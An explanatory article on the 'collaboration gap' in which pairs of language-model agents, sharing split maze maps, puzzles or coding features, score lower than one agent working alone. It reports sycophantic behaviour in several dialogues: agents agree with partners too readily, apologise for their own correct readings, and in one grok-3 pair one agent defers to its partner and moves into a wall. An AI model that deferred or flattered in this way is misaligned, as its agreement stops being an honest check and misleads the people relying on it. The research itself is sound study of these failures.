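# Coordination failures between language-model agents that must agree on each action

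## Two chat models, one shared action: background

A language-model agent is a chat model with a task, a set of rules and a channel for messages. Two such agents can work on a task together by writing to each other, and in some tasks neither may act until the other agrees. Besides solving the problem, they must then agree on each step, keep track of the steps they have taken, and recognise when the task is finished.

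In a simple example, two agents steer one marker through a maze from the top left corner. Agent A proposes a step to the right. Agent B agrees and adds that the square looks clear on its map. Agent A replies that it agrees too, and that they should move right. If B's agreement completed the step, the marker had already moved one square, and A has just proposed a second step. If the step still needed A's confirmation, the marker has only now moved. If the agents interpret the exchange differently, they will plan from different squares, even though everything they said about the maze was true.

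Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, found a similar confusion in claude-sonnet-4's dialogues. The model sometimes kept seeking agreement on the previous move when it should have proposed the next one, a pattern they call an agreement loop. They tested 32 models, including gpt-5, o3, claude-opus-4.1 and grok-4, on a maze that two agents must solve together. Nearly every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone, though stronger models have since appeared.

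### What a chat model receives

A chat model writes one message at a time, continuing a history of earlier messages. Each message has content and a role, and most current models use three roles. System messages give standing instructions, such as the persona the model should adopt and the rules it should follow. User messages contain what a person has submitted, and assistant messages contain the model's own earlier replies.

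At every turn, meaning one message by one agent, the program that runs the model sends it the whole conversation again, because the model has no other record of it. Suppose a dialogue has *T* turns and its messages average *K* tokens, the word fragments in which models read text. At turn *t* the model reads *t* − 1 earlier messages, so it reads an average of *K*(*T* − 1)/2 tokens of history per turn. For fifty turns of 200 tokens each, that average is 4,900 tokens, in addition to the instructions.

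None of the three roles fits a colleague. Agent A's messages appear in A's history as assistant messages. If a program copied one unchanged into B's history, it would look like something B had written. The program therefore has to relabel every message it copies, and commercial model APIs leave little choice of label. Many reject a history that starts with an assistant message or contains two assistant messages in a row. The system role might work as a neutral label for a third party's messages, but several popular APIs accept only one system message, either at the start of the history or outside it. Of the 32 models that Davidson and colleagues tested, seven, all from Google or Anthropic, did not accept a system message at an arbitrary point in the history. Three others accepted additional system messages without error but seemed to ignore them.

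### Three ways to connect two models

The simplest setup passes each agent's messages to its partner as user messages, so each agent treats the other as a person it serves. Training models to serve users has a well-documented side effect called sycophancy, in which some models agree with users too readily. This matters a lot when both agents must consent to a move, because the second agent's consent is the only check on a bad proposal, and an agent that would approve anything adds no information about its half of the map. A smaller problem is that some interfaces require the first message to come from a user. The experimenter then has to invent a filler line to start the dialogue, and an agent ends up with a line in its history that it didn't write but takes for its own. Nobody knows exactly how this affects the rest of the conversation.

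A transcript avoids both difficulties. The program writes out the dialogue so far as a script and sends it to the model in a single user message, asking for the next line. The partner's messages no longer appear as a user's, and no filler is needed. But developers train chat models to exchange messages, and asking them for a line of a script is unusual. Davidson had used transcripts in earlier work on negotiating agents. He and his colleagues suspect that the format makes a model behave differently than usual. If so, an experiment would partly measure how well the model handles the format.

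For the maze study, Davidson and colleagues combined the two with explicit prefixes. Each agent receives a system message saying that the user will relay messages unaltered between it and another agent. Messages from the partner begin with "[other agent]:", and those from the user begin with "[user]:". The task instructions follow as a user message, which satisfies interfaces that require the first message to come from the user. From then on, the program keeps two mirror-image histories. When A writes a message, the program stores it in A's history as an assistant message and in B's as a user message with the partner's prefix, then prompts B for a reply.

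The prefix reminds the agents that they are dealing with another model, but it is only an instruction, and the partner's messages still arrive in the slot that training has associated with people to be pleased. One of the study's dialogues shows how hard it is to tell whether that association has any effect. The agent gemini-2.5-flash insisted that one square was a wall. Its partner, grok-3-mini, pointed out that the map gemini had shared showed the square as open. Gemini said grok was absolutely right and apologised for misreading its own map. Gemini had in fact misread the map, but an agent with a habit of giving way might have sent the same apology if grok had been wrong. Closed models may also carry developer instructions that outsiders cannot see, and the experimenters could not check whether their own wording conflicted with these.

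### Private information and joint action

Private information is whatever one agent can see and the other cannot. In the maze game, each agent receives a copy of the same grid with about half the squares hidden. Together, the two copies show the whole grid, so each agent has a reason to ask what the other sees and has information to share.

A joint action is one that the agents take together and that changes the situation for both, in this case a step through the maze. Under the agreement rule, a move counts as made only once both agents have agreed to it. Davidson and colleagues chose this rule so that one careless agent could not ruin a run by itself. They also limited the agents to one move at a time, which keeps the two talking. The dialogue ends when an agent says the completion phrase "ACTI!".

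Under the prompt's rules, an action is executed "immediately" once both agents agree on it, so agreement and execution are the same event. No program tracks the pair's position or reports it to them during the dialogue, so each agent has to infer it from the messages so far. An agent that loses track has no board to check and can only reread the conversation that confused it. After the dialogue ends, another language model, the grader, reads the transcript and extracts the agreed moves.

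### Grounding

Psychologists of language call the work two speakers do to make sure they understand each other "grounding". In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) say that uttering a sentence is not enough to contribute to a conversation. A contribution has a presentation phase, in which one person offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it and the first takes that evidence as good enough. Perfect understanding is out of reach, so people aim for mutual belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The criterion is stricter for a telephone number than for gossip, which is why callers to directory enquiries usually repeat the digits back.

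One difficulty with the theory is that if every utterance needs acceptance, and an acceptance is itself an utterance, then each "yes" needs another "yes" in return, without end. People avoid this because some evidence of understanding requires no separate acceptance. The most useful kind is a relevant next turn. Someone who answers a question shows that they understood it and also moves the conversation forward. In the maze, an agreement loop occurs when neither agent follows an acceptance with a new proposal. An agent that responds to "shall we move right?" with "yes, and from there I suggest down" avoids the loop by accepting one move and proposing another.

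Clark and Brennan also argue that the medium changes how much effort grounding takes. Face to face, a listener can nod or murmur while the speaker is still talking, and steady attention is itself evidence of understanding. Typed messages lack these signals, but both parties can reread them. Two chat models are an extreme case because their messages arrive whole and in strict alternation. Nothing is misheard and nobody interrupts, but even the smallest acknowledgement takes an entire turn. Clark and Brennan observe that people try to do more within each turn when changing speakers takes more effort. By that reasoning, an agent should put its map, its notation and its proposal into one message, though a model trained on human conversation may well not do so.

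### People in the same predicament

The maze task comes from experiments on people. In *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, Garrod and Anderson (1987) recorded 56 games by 29 pairs of Glasgow undergraduates. The players sat in separate rooms, each with a screen showing a maze of boxes and paths, and could see only their own marker and goal. Gates blocked some of the paths. To change the gates, a player had to guide their partner onto a switch the partner could not see, so the two kept telling each other where they were. Unlike the agents, they spoke aloud, and each moved their own marker without needing the other's consent.

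The transcripts contain 1,396 descriptions of locations, which fall into four kinds. Players described a route ("go two along and two up") in 36.8% of them, used coordinates such as "C 4" in 23.4%, named a line and a place on it in 22.5%, and picked out a shape in the maze and a position within it in 17.3%. Partners came to favor the same kind of description. Of the 20 pairs compared, 10 (50%) shared a predominant kind in their first game and 19 (95%) did in their second, compared with about 29% expected by chance.

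Players rarely arrived at a shared description scheme by discussing it. Garrod and Anderson identified explicit negotiation of terms in only 15 games, generally after the players had run into trouble, and the negotiated scheme predicted 59% of their later descriptions. Most players simply framed each description by the same rules they had needed to interpret their partner's last one. Garrod and Doherty (1994) later used the maze game in *Conversation, co-ordination and convention* to study how groups of players develop shared description languages.

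Copying the partner's scheme takes little effort, but it has a weakness that matters for machines. A speaker assumes that both partners share a scheme until something contradicts it, and with an abstract scheme that can take a long time. In a five-by-five grid, for example, the centre square is "C 3" whichever corner one counts from, so two partners can both use the label without noticing that they are counting from different corners.

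In the study by Davidson and colleagues, two copies of grok-3 agreed to move into a wall because they read coordinates differently. One gave squares as (row, column) without saying so, and the other adopted the notation but took it to mean (column, row). The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) read the same either way, so they didn't reveal the mismatch. When the second agent reported a wall at (1,2), the first agent's map showed that square as open. The first agent could have inferred that the notations differed. Instead, it deferred to its partner, apologised for its earlier suggestion, and agreed to step down, where the wall actually was.

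### Fixing the language in advance

Earlier designers of software agents avoided much of this by fixing the format of messages in advance. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a research programme funded by the US defence agency ARPA. *KQML*, by Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, describes a message as having three layers. The innermost is the content, written in whatever formal language the agents use. The middle layer is a performative, a label that marks the content as, for example, a question, an assertion or a command. Performatives are drawn from about two dozen reserved names, such as "ask-one", "tell" and "subscribe". The outer layer identifies the sender, the recipient and the message. A query about an airport's location would carry the label "ask-one", the query itself, and the name of the ontology, the shared vocabulary that defines its terms. KQML software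 routes messages without looking at the content, so the agents at both ends must already share that vocabulary or be able to translate between their own.

FIPA (2002), the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, standardised a similar format with fields for the conversation a message belongs to and the earlier message it answers. In a companion library of message types, FIPA (2002) defined agreement itself. When agent *i* agrees with agent *j* to perform an act under a condition φ, the definition reads:

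⟨*i*, agree(*j*, ⟨*i*, act⟩, φ)⟩ ≡ ⟨*i*, inform(*j*, I*ᵢ* Done(⟨*i*, act⟩, φ))⟩

In words, *i* informs *j* that it intends the act to be done once φ holds. The message names the act and who is to perform it, and can cite the request it answers. It expresses an intention, so agreeing to an act is distinct from having done it. The sender must also not believe that the receiver already has a view on whether the intention exists, so an agent that followed the standard could not keep confirming an agreement that it believed its partner had registered. A chat model's "sounds good, let's move right" has none of these properties unless the model supplies them in its own words.

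Agent communication languages required everyone to adopt a common standard, and not everyone did. Singh (1998), in *Agent Communication Languages*, reported that after the languages had been used for years in proprietary systems, agents from different vendors, or even different research projects, still could not communicate with each other. He attributed part of the problem to people's conflicting wishes to standardise a language and to allow dialects of it.

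Newer protocols for language-model systems, including Anthropic's MCP and Google's A2A, are another such attempt. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that fixed formats make outputs easier to parse and reduce failures in deployed systems, and a company that runs both agents can impose a format. They see two obstacles when the agents belong to different parties: nobody can specify a protocol in advance for every situation the agents will meet, and nobody can force the other party's agent to follow it. FIPA warned developers that using its message language without an agreed interaction protocol was "an extremely ambitious undertaking". Two chat models that share only ordinary language have neither an agreed protocol nor a formal message language.

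## The collaborative maze game and its rules

Davidson and colleagues needed a task that two models could carry out in ordinary language and that a program could score. In a maze, partners have to agree on one of several equally good ways to describe the grid, as the Glasgow players did, but a program can easily check their route. A single agent can attempt the maze too, which helps separate skill at mazes from skill at working together. The experimenters can make the task harder just by enlarging the grid or adding walls.

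### Building and dividing the maze

For each run, a program generates a square grid containing a start, a goal, open squares and walls. In the main experiments the grid measured 6×6, walls filled 30% of it, and the average route from start to goal took 7 to 9 steps. Davidson and colleagues chose these settings so that most models could solve the mazes alone. With harder mazes, a pair might fail simply because its members were bad at mazes. They also tested solo agents on grids from 4×4 to 18×18. When the map came in two partial copies, most models' scores dropped drastically above 6×6. They used fixed random seeds to compare models fairly.

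The program then chooses at random which squares to hide in each agent's copy. A smaller maze illustrates the result:

```
Full maze     Agent A     Agent B

  @.#.         @.??        @?#.
  #..#         ??.#        #.??
  .#..         .??.        ?#.?
  ..#*         ?.#*        .??*
```

Here `@` is the start, `*` the goal, `.` an open square, `#` a wall and `?` a hidden square. The start and goal are visible on both maps. Every other square is visible on exactly one of them, as in the sample maps that Davidson and colleagues printed with their prompts.

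The shortest path has six moves: right, down, right, down, right, down. Neither agent can be sure of it alone, because agent A's map leaves six possible six-move routes and agent B's leaves three. Only one route fits both maps. A can see that the first square on this route is open, B can see the second, A the third, and so on to the goal, so at nearly every step one agent has to rely on the other's report.

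The maps overlap only at the start and goal, so they can never contradict each other. If two agents disagree about whether a square is a wall, at least one has misread its map or made something up, or they are using different names for the squares.

Random hiding does not guarantee that the agents need each other's information. An eight-step route has seven squares between start and goal. If each square is equally likely to go to either agent, one of them will see all seven in about 1 maze in 64. That agent could plan the whole route alone, though it would still need its partner to agree to every move.

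### The rules in the prompt

Both agents receive the same instructions, apart from the map. The prompt introduces a collaborative maze game called "ACTI" and explains why the agents will need to share information. Seven rules follow:

1. Each move goes to a neighbouring square: up, down, left or right.
2. Agents cannot move diagonally or through walls.
3. The game ends when the agents reach the goal, "or if you step into a wall".
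4. The game is "timed for speed and put on a leader board so hurry up!"
5. Agents can take only one action per turn.
6. "An action is immediately considered executed once both agents agree."
7. Agents should be sure to say "ACTI!" after reaching the goal.

The fourth rule pressures agents to move quickly, although neither of the study's outcome measures depends on speed. The prompt does not mention the actual limit of 50 turns. An agent in a hurry might skip sharing its map. Solo agents received the same instruction, but it may have hurt pairs more, since a pair has more to discuss before it can move safely.

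The fifty-turn limit is generous. If agents accept the last proposal and make the next one in the same message, a nine-step route takes ten turns. If they use separate messages, it takes eighteen. Davidson and colleagues found that dialogues typically ended within 20 to 40 messages and rarely failed because they reached the limit.

The rules are also ambiguous, because the prompt does not specify that the two agents share a single position, and "you" could mean either one agent or the pair. In one dialogue between two copies of claude-sonnet-4, the first agent announced that it was moving down, without waiting for agreement. The second noticed this and moved right. The two had split up to explore separately. The rules do not explicitly forbid this, but the scoring assumes a shared position, so the run counted as a failure. Davidson and colleagues consider such cases rare and do not think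 they explain the overall results. Still, a failure like this one reflects the unclear instructions as much as the model's ability to collaborate.

### Position and ending exist only in the dialogue

No simulator executes the moves, so the maps never change. The prompt's legend describes `@` as the "Current Position", but this is true only until the first move. After three moves in the example maze, the pair stands at row 2, column 3, while both maps still show `@` in the top left corner.

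The agents' position is easier to track when they name coordinates than when they give directions. An agent that writes "let's move to row 3, column 3" restates the position with every move, while one that writes "let's move down" leaves its partner to add up all the moves so far, and if the partner miscounts one agreed move, the count is wrong from then on. Davidson and colleagues noticed that many of the smaller models used directions, which made the position increasingly difficult to track.

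No program enforces the walls during the dialogue either. Suppose the pair has reached row 2, column 2, and agrees to move down into a wall. Under the rules, this move ends the game. But unless one of the agents notices the mistake, they may keep planning from that square for another thirty turns, and the error is found only at grading.

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, used the same grid size and wall density but removed most of this bookkeeping. They asked for one move at a time and marked the current square on the map with `@`. Their agents exchanged messages for a fixed number of rounds, and the last speaker's choice was final, so the agents didn't need to agree or use a completion phrase. Every maze ran from the top left corner to the bottom right and had a single correct solution.

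Even when each agent received its partner's full response, same-model pairs of GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano alone solved more than 85% of them when given the complete map. Losing track of the position is therefore unlikely to be the only reason pairs fail. However, a maze counted as solved only if every move along the route was correct, and the results are not directly comparable with those of Davidson and colleagues.

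In the original game, either agent can end the dialogue alone by writing the completion phrase, "ACTI!", even though every move requires both agents. In the example maze, suppose agent A miscounts at row 2, column 3, wrongly concludes that the pair has reached the goal, and writes the phrase. The dialogue ends halfway along the route, even if B has the correct position, because no program checks whether they have arrived.

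### From transcript to route

The grader, here gpt-4.1, records for each turn of the transcript whether the agents agreed on a move or only considered one, and which squares or directions they meant. It also records how they described the grid: whether they counted from 0 or 1, which corner they counted from, whether they put the row or column first, and whether they used numbers, letters or directions.

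The same square can have many labels, depending on these details. The square at row 2, column 3 of the example is (2,3) to an agent that counts from 1 and puts the row first. It is (1,2) to an agent that counts from 0, (3,2) to one that puts the column first, and (3,3) to one that counts rows upward from the bottom left. Two starting numbers, four corners and two orders give 16 numerical schemes. A program translates the extracted route under many such schemes, tests each version against the original maze, and keeps the most favourable result.

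This protects a pair that shares an unusual notation. It helps little when the two agents use different notations, because no single translation fits both. In principle, it could also accept a mistaken route that happened to be legal under a scheme neither agent was using. The program did wrongly mark runs by copies of gpt-5 as failures, because it did not recognise their format for squares, "r1c2". Repeated gradings mostly agreed, so the extraction appears reasonably stable.

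### Scoring partial progress

Davidson and colleagues report two measures. One is binary success, which is 1 if the agreed moves form a correct path from start to goal, even if it isn't the shortest, and 0 otherwise. In one run, two copies of claude-opus-4.1 visited almost every open square on the way to the goal and used all 50 turns.

The weighted outcome gives credit for partial progress:

weighted outcome = (*a* − *b*) / *a*

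Here *a* is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and *b* is the distance to the goal from the last valid position. In the example maze, *a* is 6. A pair that stops after one move has 5 moves to go and scores (6 − 5)/6, or about 0.17. A pair that stops at row 2, column 3 has 3 moves to go and scores 0.5. If it instead agrees to step right from there, into the wall, it still scores 0.5, because row 2, column 3 was its last valid position. A pair that reaches the goal scores 1. Binary success is 0 in all of these cases except the last.

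The score is negative when a pair ends up farther from the goal than it started. This cannot happen in the example maze, where the start is the farthest square the pair can reach. But if the wall at row 2, column 1 were open, the pair could walk down the left side and into the dead end at row 4, column 2, which is 4 legal moves from the start and 8 from the goal. A pair that ended there would score (6 − 8)/6, or about −0.33, compared with 0 for never moving.

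The two measures can differ widely for the same runs. Two copies of gpt-4.1-mini had an average weighted outcome of 0.39 but solved only about 1% of their mazes. The figures were 0.88 and 66% for o3, and 0.99 and 97% for gpt-5, the strongest pair in the study. Much stronger models have appeared since.

Binary success gives the same score to a pair that stopped one square short and a pair that never agreed on anything. The weighted outcome distinguishes them, which makes it more useful for comparing weak models, but a mid-range score is not good evidence of planning. In the example maze, the only legal first move is to the right, so a pair could score its first 0.17 without understanding the maze. Readers can also easily mistake an average of 0.39 for a success rate of 39%.

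### Thirty-two tasks built the same way

A single game cannot show whether these difficulties are peculiar to mazes. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended the design to 32 tasks and ran them on eleven models, including gpt-5, claude-sonnet-4-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In each task, a program generates a puzzle and divides it between two agents, who have to reach an answer by exchanging messages. The tasks fall into three families:

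| Family | Tasks | Example | What partners must align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 11 | Find a route through a maze | Frames of reference, such as which corner to count from |
| Relational | 11 | Answer questions about a family tree | Names and categories |
| Constraint satisfaction | 10 | Schedule meetings across time zones | Numbering and order |

In the family-tree task, each parent-child link appears in only one agent's view, so finding someone's grandparent may require one link from each agent. In the scheduling task, each agent knows when half of the participants are free, and the pair must find a time for each meeting when everyone required can attend. Most of the 32 tasks adapt well-known puzzles or standard computing problems, so the new element is mainly the division of information between two agents.

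Sun and colleagues require every task to have four properties, three of which they take from the maze study. A task must be *solo-trivial*, meaning that one agent with all the information should nearly always solve it. Otherwise a pair and a solo agent might get similar scores only because neither could solve the puzzle. Two tasks did not meet this standard: a crossword and Numberlink, a puzzle in which the solver connects pairs of endpoints with paths. Sun and colleagues report those results but treat them as exploratory.

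A task must also be *union-necessary*, meaning that the two agents' views together contain the whole puzzle but neither view alone is enough to determine the answer. If one agent could see everything, it could ignore its partner and do as well as it would alone, however badly the two communicated. The example maze meets this requirement because the agents can be certain of the route only when they combine their maps.

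The answer must be *algorithmically verifiable*, so that a fixed program can compute the solution and assign a score between 0 and 1. No language model assigns the score, but in this study gpt-4o-mini first had to extract the pair's answer from the dialogue, and it could make mistakes.

Finally, the content must be *multiply expressible*, with several equally good ways to describe it. Sun and colleagues argue that if there were only one standard form, an agent could send its view in that form and its partner could merge the two views without effort. This property has limits in the maze. Both grids have the same shape and orientation, so Agent A can copy out the four rows of its map and B can lay them over its own. Having several possible descriptions lets partners misunderstand each other, but a sensible pair can avoid most misunderstandings.

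The families also differ in how far an error spreads. One wrong step invalidates the rest of a path, but a wrong answer about a family tree affects only that question. In a schedule, one bad placement can force others. Some of the difference between families may therefore come from how the scoring treats a single error, not just from how well the agents communicated.

The two studies even score the maze differently. Sun and colleagues count the valid moves at the start of the proposed route and divide by the length of the shortest path. Stopping at row 2, column 3 of the example would again score 0.5. But their rule, taken literally, would score the four legal moves into the dead end as 4/6, or about 0.67, whereas the weighted outcome gives −0.33.

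Their dialogues can also run twice as long, up to 100 turns, because the cap is 50 exchanges of one message from each agent. Either agent can end the dialogue by writing "ACTI!" with a proposed answer. If the pair reaches the cap first, the run is scored on the best answer either agent proposed.

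## How pairs compare with one agent working alone

A pair's score is hard to interpret without a solo score, so Davidson and colleagues tested each model in three conditions. In the solo-full condition, one agent sees the whole map. In the solo-distributed condition, one agent sees both partial maps, one printed below the other, and has to merge them. In the third condition, two independent copies of the model each see one partial map and have to tell each other what they see.

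The drop from solo-full to solo-distributed shows how much a model loses when it has to merge two maps. The further drop from solo-distributed to the pair shows how much it loses when two agents hold the maps instead of one. The collaboration gap is the sum of these two drops. For example, a model that scored 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 in the three conditions would lose 0.05 to merging and another 0.30 to working as a pair, for a gap of 0.35.

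In principle, a pair could avoid most of the second loss. Agent A could copy its map into its first message, which would give agent B the same information as the solo-distributed agent. B could then plan the whole route and propose it one move at a time, and A would only have to agree. A model that does well when given both maps could use this simple strategy to do nearly as well in a pair.

The conditions also differ in ways that have little to do with sharing information. A solo agent writes out its whole route as a list of coordinates, gets one chance to review it, and submits it. A pair commits to one move at a time, has to keep track of its position, and can end the game by mistake. The second drop reflects all these differences, and it might be smaller if a pair could submit a finished route.

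### Results on the maze

Davidson and colleagues collected 100 attempts per model in each solo condition and 100 per same-model pair. Working alone with the whole map, about half of the 32 models scored almost perfectly, and most had an average weighted outcome above 0.5. About a third of the models did significantly worse alone with the two partial maps, and nearly all did significantly worse in pairs.

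The table shows how eight of the models did when paired with a copy of themselves:

| Model | Weighted outcome | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| claude-opus-4.1 | 0.85 | 72% |
| claude-sonnet-4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| grok-3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| gpt-5-nano | 0.38 | 5% |

The 95% margins of error are at most 0.05 for the weighted outcomes and 7 percentage points for the share of mazes solved.

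The two measures differ most near the bottom of the table. There, gpt-4.1-mini almost never solved a maze with a copy of itself, though it can solve these mazes alone. The measures can also rank models differently. The o3 pairs got slightly closer to the goal on average than the claude-opus-4.1 pairs but solved fewer mazes, although both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The two columns together also hint at how pairs fail. Suppose a route has eight moves, a pair gets each move right with probability 0.79, and its first mistake ends the run. The pair would complete 0.79⁸, or about 15%, of its routes, and on average it would get 40% of the way. The grok-3 pairs came close to this pattern. The gpt-4.1-mini pairs got about as far on average but almost never finished, so their mistakes were probably not spread evenly along the route. Mistakes may have become more likely as the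 dialogue went on, since many of the smaller models gave directions instead of coordinates.

At the top of the table, gpt-5 has no measurable gap, since its few failed runs were scoring errors.

### How much of the loss comes from working together

Sun and colleagues measured the gap on their 32 tasks with eleven models. For a model *M* and a task *T*, they define it as

gap(*M*, *T*) = *s*(solo-full) − *s*(pair)

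where each *s* is the model's average score over 50 rollouts. For a mixed pair, they subtract the pair's score from the solo score of the stronger model. They also divide the gap by the solo-full score to get the proportion lost, because a drop of 0.2 matters more to a model that scores 0.4 alone than to one that scores 0.8.

On average, pairs scored 28% lower than one agent working alone. The loss was 44% on spatial tasks such as mazes, 24% on relational tasks such as family trees, and 15% on constraint-satisfaction tasks such as scheduling. All eleven models showed the same order of losses. As noted earlier, some of this difference may come from the scoring rules.

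Sun and colleagues also ran the solo-distributed condition, which lets them divide the gap into its two parts. These are the averages over all eleven models:

| | Spatial | Relational | Constraint satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo-full | 0.748 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
| Solo-distributed | 0.699 | 0.869 | 0.841 |
| Same-model pair | 0.426 | 0.697 | 0.738 |
| Lost by merging two views | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
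| Lost by working as a pair | 0.273 | 0.172 | 0.103 |
| Share of the gap lost by working as a pair | 85% | 86% | 80% |

A single agent with both views kept between 93% and 97% of its solo-full score. Most of the loss appeared only when the views were split between two agents. Sun and colleagues call this part of the loss "coordination" and conclude that pairs fail because of how the agents behave in conversation, not because the models cannot reason about the puzzle.

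The results support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. The models can clearly merge two views when given both. But "coordination" here means whatever loss in performance remains after subtracting the loss from merging, so it includes the effect of every other difference between the conditions. If an agent miscopies its map into a message, the error counts as a coordination failure, although the model may also be unable to copy a grid accurately.

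Sun and colleagues wanted tasks that a solo agent would nearly always solve, but the average solo-full score on spatial tasks was only about 0.75, and gpt-4o-mini averaged 0.575 over all 32 tasks. So for the weaker models, the gap measures coordination less cleanly than intended.

Davidson and colleagues found that merging significantly hurt about a third of their models, while Sun and colleagues found a small average loss. These findings can both be true, because if a third of the models lost 0.15 and the rest lost nothing, the average loss would be only 0.05, about what the table shows for spatial tasks. The studies also tested different models, and mazes are only one of the 32 tasks. In both studies, working as a pair either hurt far more models than merging did or caused a far larger loss.

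### When two agents beat one

Sun and colleagues prove that a pair of agents cannot beat one agent that has all the information, provided the solo agent uses the best possible strategy. Whatever the two agents say to each other, their dialogue is in effect a procedure that starts from the whole puzzle, split in two, and ends with an answer. A solo agent with the whole puzzle could follow the same procedure by playing both parts, so its best strategy must score at least as well.

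Real models do not use the best possible strategy. Let *V*\* be the score of that strategy. The gap can then be rewritten as

gap = (*V*\* − pair score) − (*V*\* − solo score)

The difference between the two brackets can be negative, even though neither bracket can be. For example, if a model scores 0.80 alone because it sometimes overlooks a constraint, and two copies score 0.85 because one catches what the other missed, the gap is −0.05. The gap was also negative for claude-sonnet-4-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose pairs did better than the solo agent on constraint-satisfaction tasks. Sun and colleagues say this is because a model can behave differently in a dialogue than it does alone.

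The same equation shows that the gap is a net result, so a small gap does not prove good coordination. Two agents may lose points through misunderstandings and win them back by checking each other's work.

Teams can also outperform a single agent because they can take more actions at once. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game to complete tasks such as mining ore, smelting it and forging weapons. Each agent had its own skills and equipment and could take one action per round. Teams of Gemini 3 Flash agents completed 52.0% of the tasks, while a single agent with all the roles and items completed 28.6%.

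This comparison favours teams by design. The tasks were written to require several agents and have a limited number of rounds, and ten agents can take ten actions in a round while one agent takes one. In the maze, there is only one marker to move, so a second agent adds no speed. The solo figure is not a whole number, so it cannot come from single runs of all 100 tasks. But the teams scored 54.3% on a subset of 35 tasks, so the difference probably does not depend on which tasks the solo agent attempted.

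Even in this game, when Shu and colleagues stopped the agents from sending messages, the teams completed only 22.9% of the tasks, fewer than the single agent did.

### Dialogue length, turn limits and the review step

Length alone is unlikely to explain why pairs did worse in the maze study. The median message was under 100 tokens long, so a typical dialogue came to a few thousand tokens at most, far less than any of the models could handle. The kind of text may still matter, because an agent in a pair reads a history of guesses, corrections and abandoned proposals, while a solo agent reads two clean maps.

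Turn limits also explain little of the gap. When Sun and colleagues excluded dialogues that reached the limit, their average gap shrank by less than one percentage point.

The solo agent's review step deserves more attention. In both studies, the solo agent could check and revise its answer once before submitting it. Sun and colleagues consider this fair because a pair also gets several passes over its answer, one with each new message. To see how much the step mattered, they compared solo-full scores with and without it:

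| Model | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.575 | 0.569 |
| gpt-5 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | 0.945 | 0.899 |

They conclude that removing the review would, if anything, widen the gap, but this is backwards. The gap is the solo score minus the pair score, so lowering the solo score narrows it.

The review step makes a negligible difference for two of the models but a large one for claude-sonnet-4-5. Two copies of that model averaged 0.869, which is 0.076 below the solo agent when it reviews its answer and 0.030 below when it doesn't. The paper describes 0.869 in one place as the average of a same-model pair and in another as a solo score. The first description is probably right, since the solo scores in the table are higher. If so, more than half of the model's 0.076 gap comes from the solo agent's review, mostly on path-finding tasks, where the agent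 removed invalid detours from its routes.

Whether the review step is fair depends on how much a pair benefits from its extra turns. Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MT-PingEval* with games in which each player has private information. They fixed the total number of tokens the players could write and varied the number of turns. With 1,000 tokens, for example, two players might each send one message of 500 tokens or five messages of 100 tokens.

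The models generally did no better with more turns, and often did worse, although extra turns should help by letting players ask for exactly what they need and adjust to the answer instead of describing everything at once. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute part of this result to tokens wasted on apologies and uncritical agreement. In an image-guessing game, people were more accurate than the models and used far fewer tokens.

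The total stayed the same, so longer dialogues cannot explain the result. Shorter messages might explain it, since each one needs some words to connect it to the conversation, but people seem to manage this without much trouble. The study has no solo condition, so it does not measure the collaboration gap, but it suggests that a pair's extra turns may help less than an agent's review of its own work.

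### Two agents writing code

Mazes and logic puzzles are artificial tasks, and requiring agents to agree on each action makes them more artificial. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap in programming, where two agents can work at the same time without needing each other's consent.

The study used 652 tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. Each task consists of two features, which are additions or fixes to the same version of the code. In the paired condition, each agent implements one feature in its own copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time but cannot see each other's files. When both have finished, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if every test passes. In the solo condition, one agent implements both features.

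The features are compatible, and the researchers wrote a joint solution for each set to prove it. But they chose features that affect overlapping parts of the code. In 77.3% of the tasks, even the reference solutions for the two features conflict when merged without changes, so an agent that ignores its partner is likely to cause problems.

| Model | Tasks completed solo | Tasks completed by a pair |
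|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

Across the five models, pairs completed about 46% fewer tasks than solo agents. The paper also gives figures of 30%, 41% and around 50%, depending on the measure and the models. Pairs did worse even though each agent had only half the work and could take up to 100 actions of its own.

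One clear advantage of the solo agent is that it never has to merge two sets of changes. Khatua and colleagues tested whether messages help pairs with merging by running the same tasks without messages. GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 27.9% of tasks either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs succeeded on 25.9% with messages and 27.3% without. Messages reduced the number of conflicts between the two sets of changes for most models, but avoiding a conflict did not make the merged code work.

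In one such failure, two agents had to extend a function that groups the items in a list. One was adding an option, meant to be off by default, to treat upper-case and lower-case letters as different. The other was adding an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, almost entirely about which lines each would edit. To avoid a conflict, the second agent added both options itself. It told its partner that the letter-case option was on by default, and neither agent noticed the mistake.

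The researchers also read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause. In 42% of them, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but carried on as if it had not. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in 26% the agents failed to exchange the information they needed, for example because one ignored the other's question. These proportions come from a small sample and rely on human judgement, but they suggest that most failures happened after the agents had told each other something useful.

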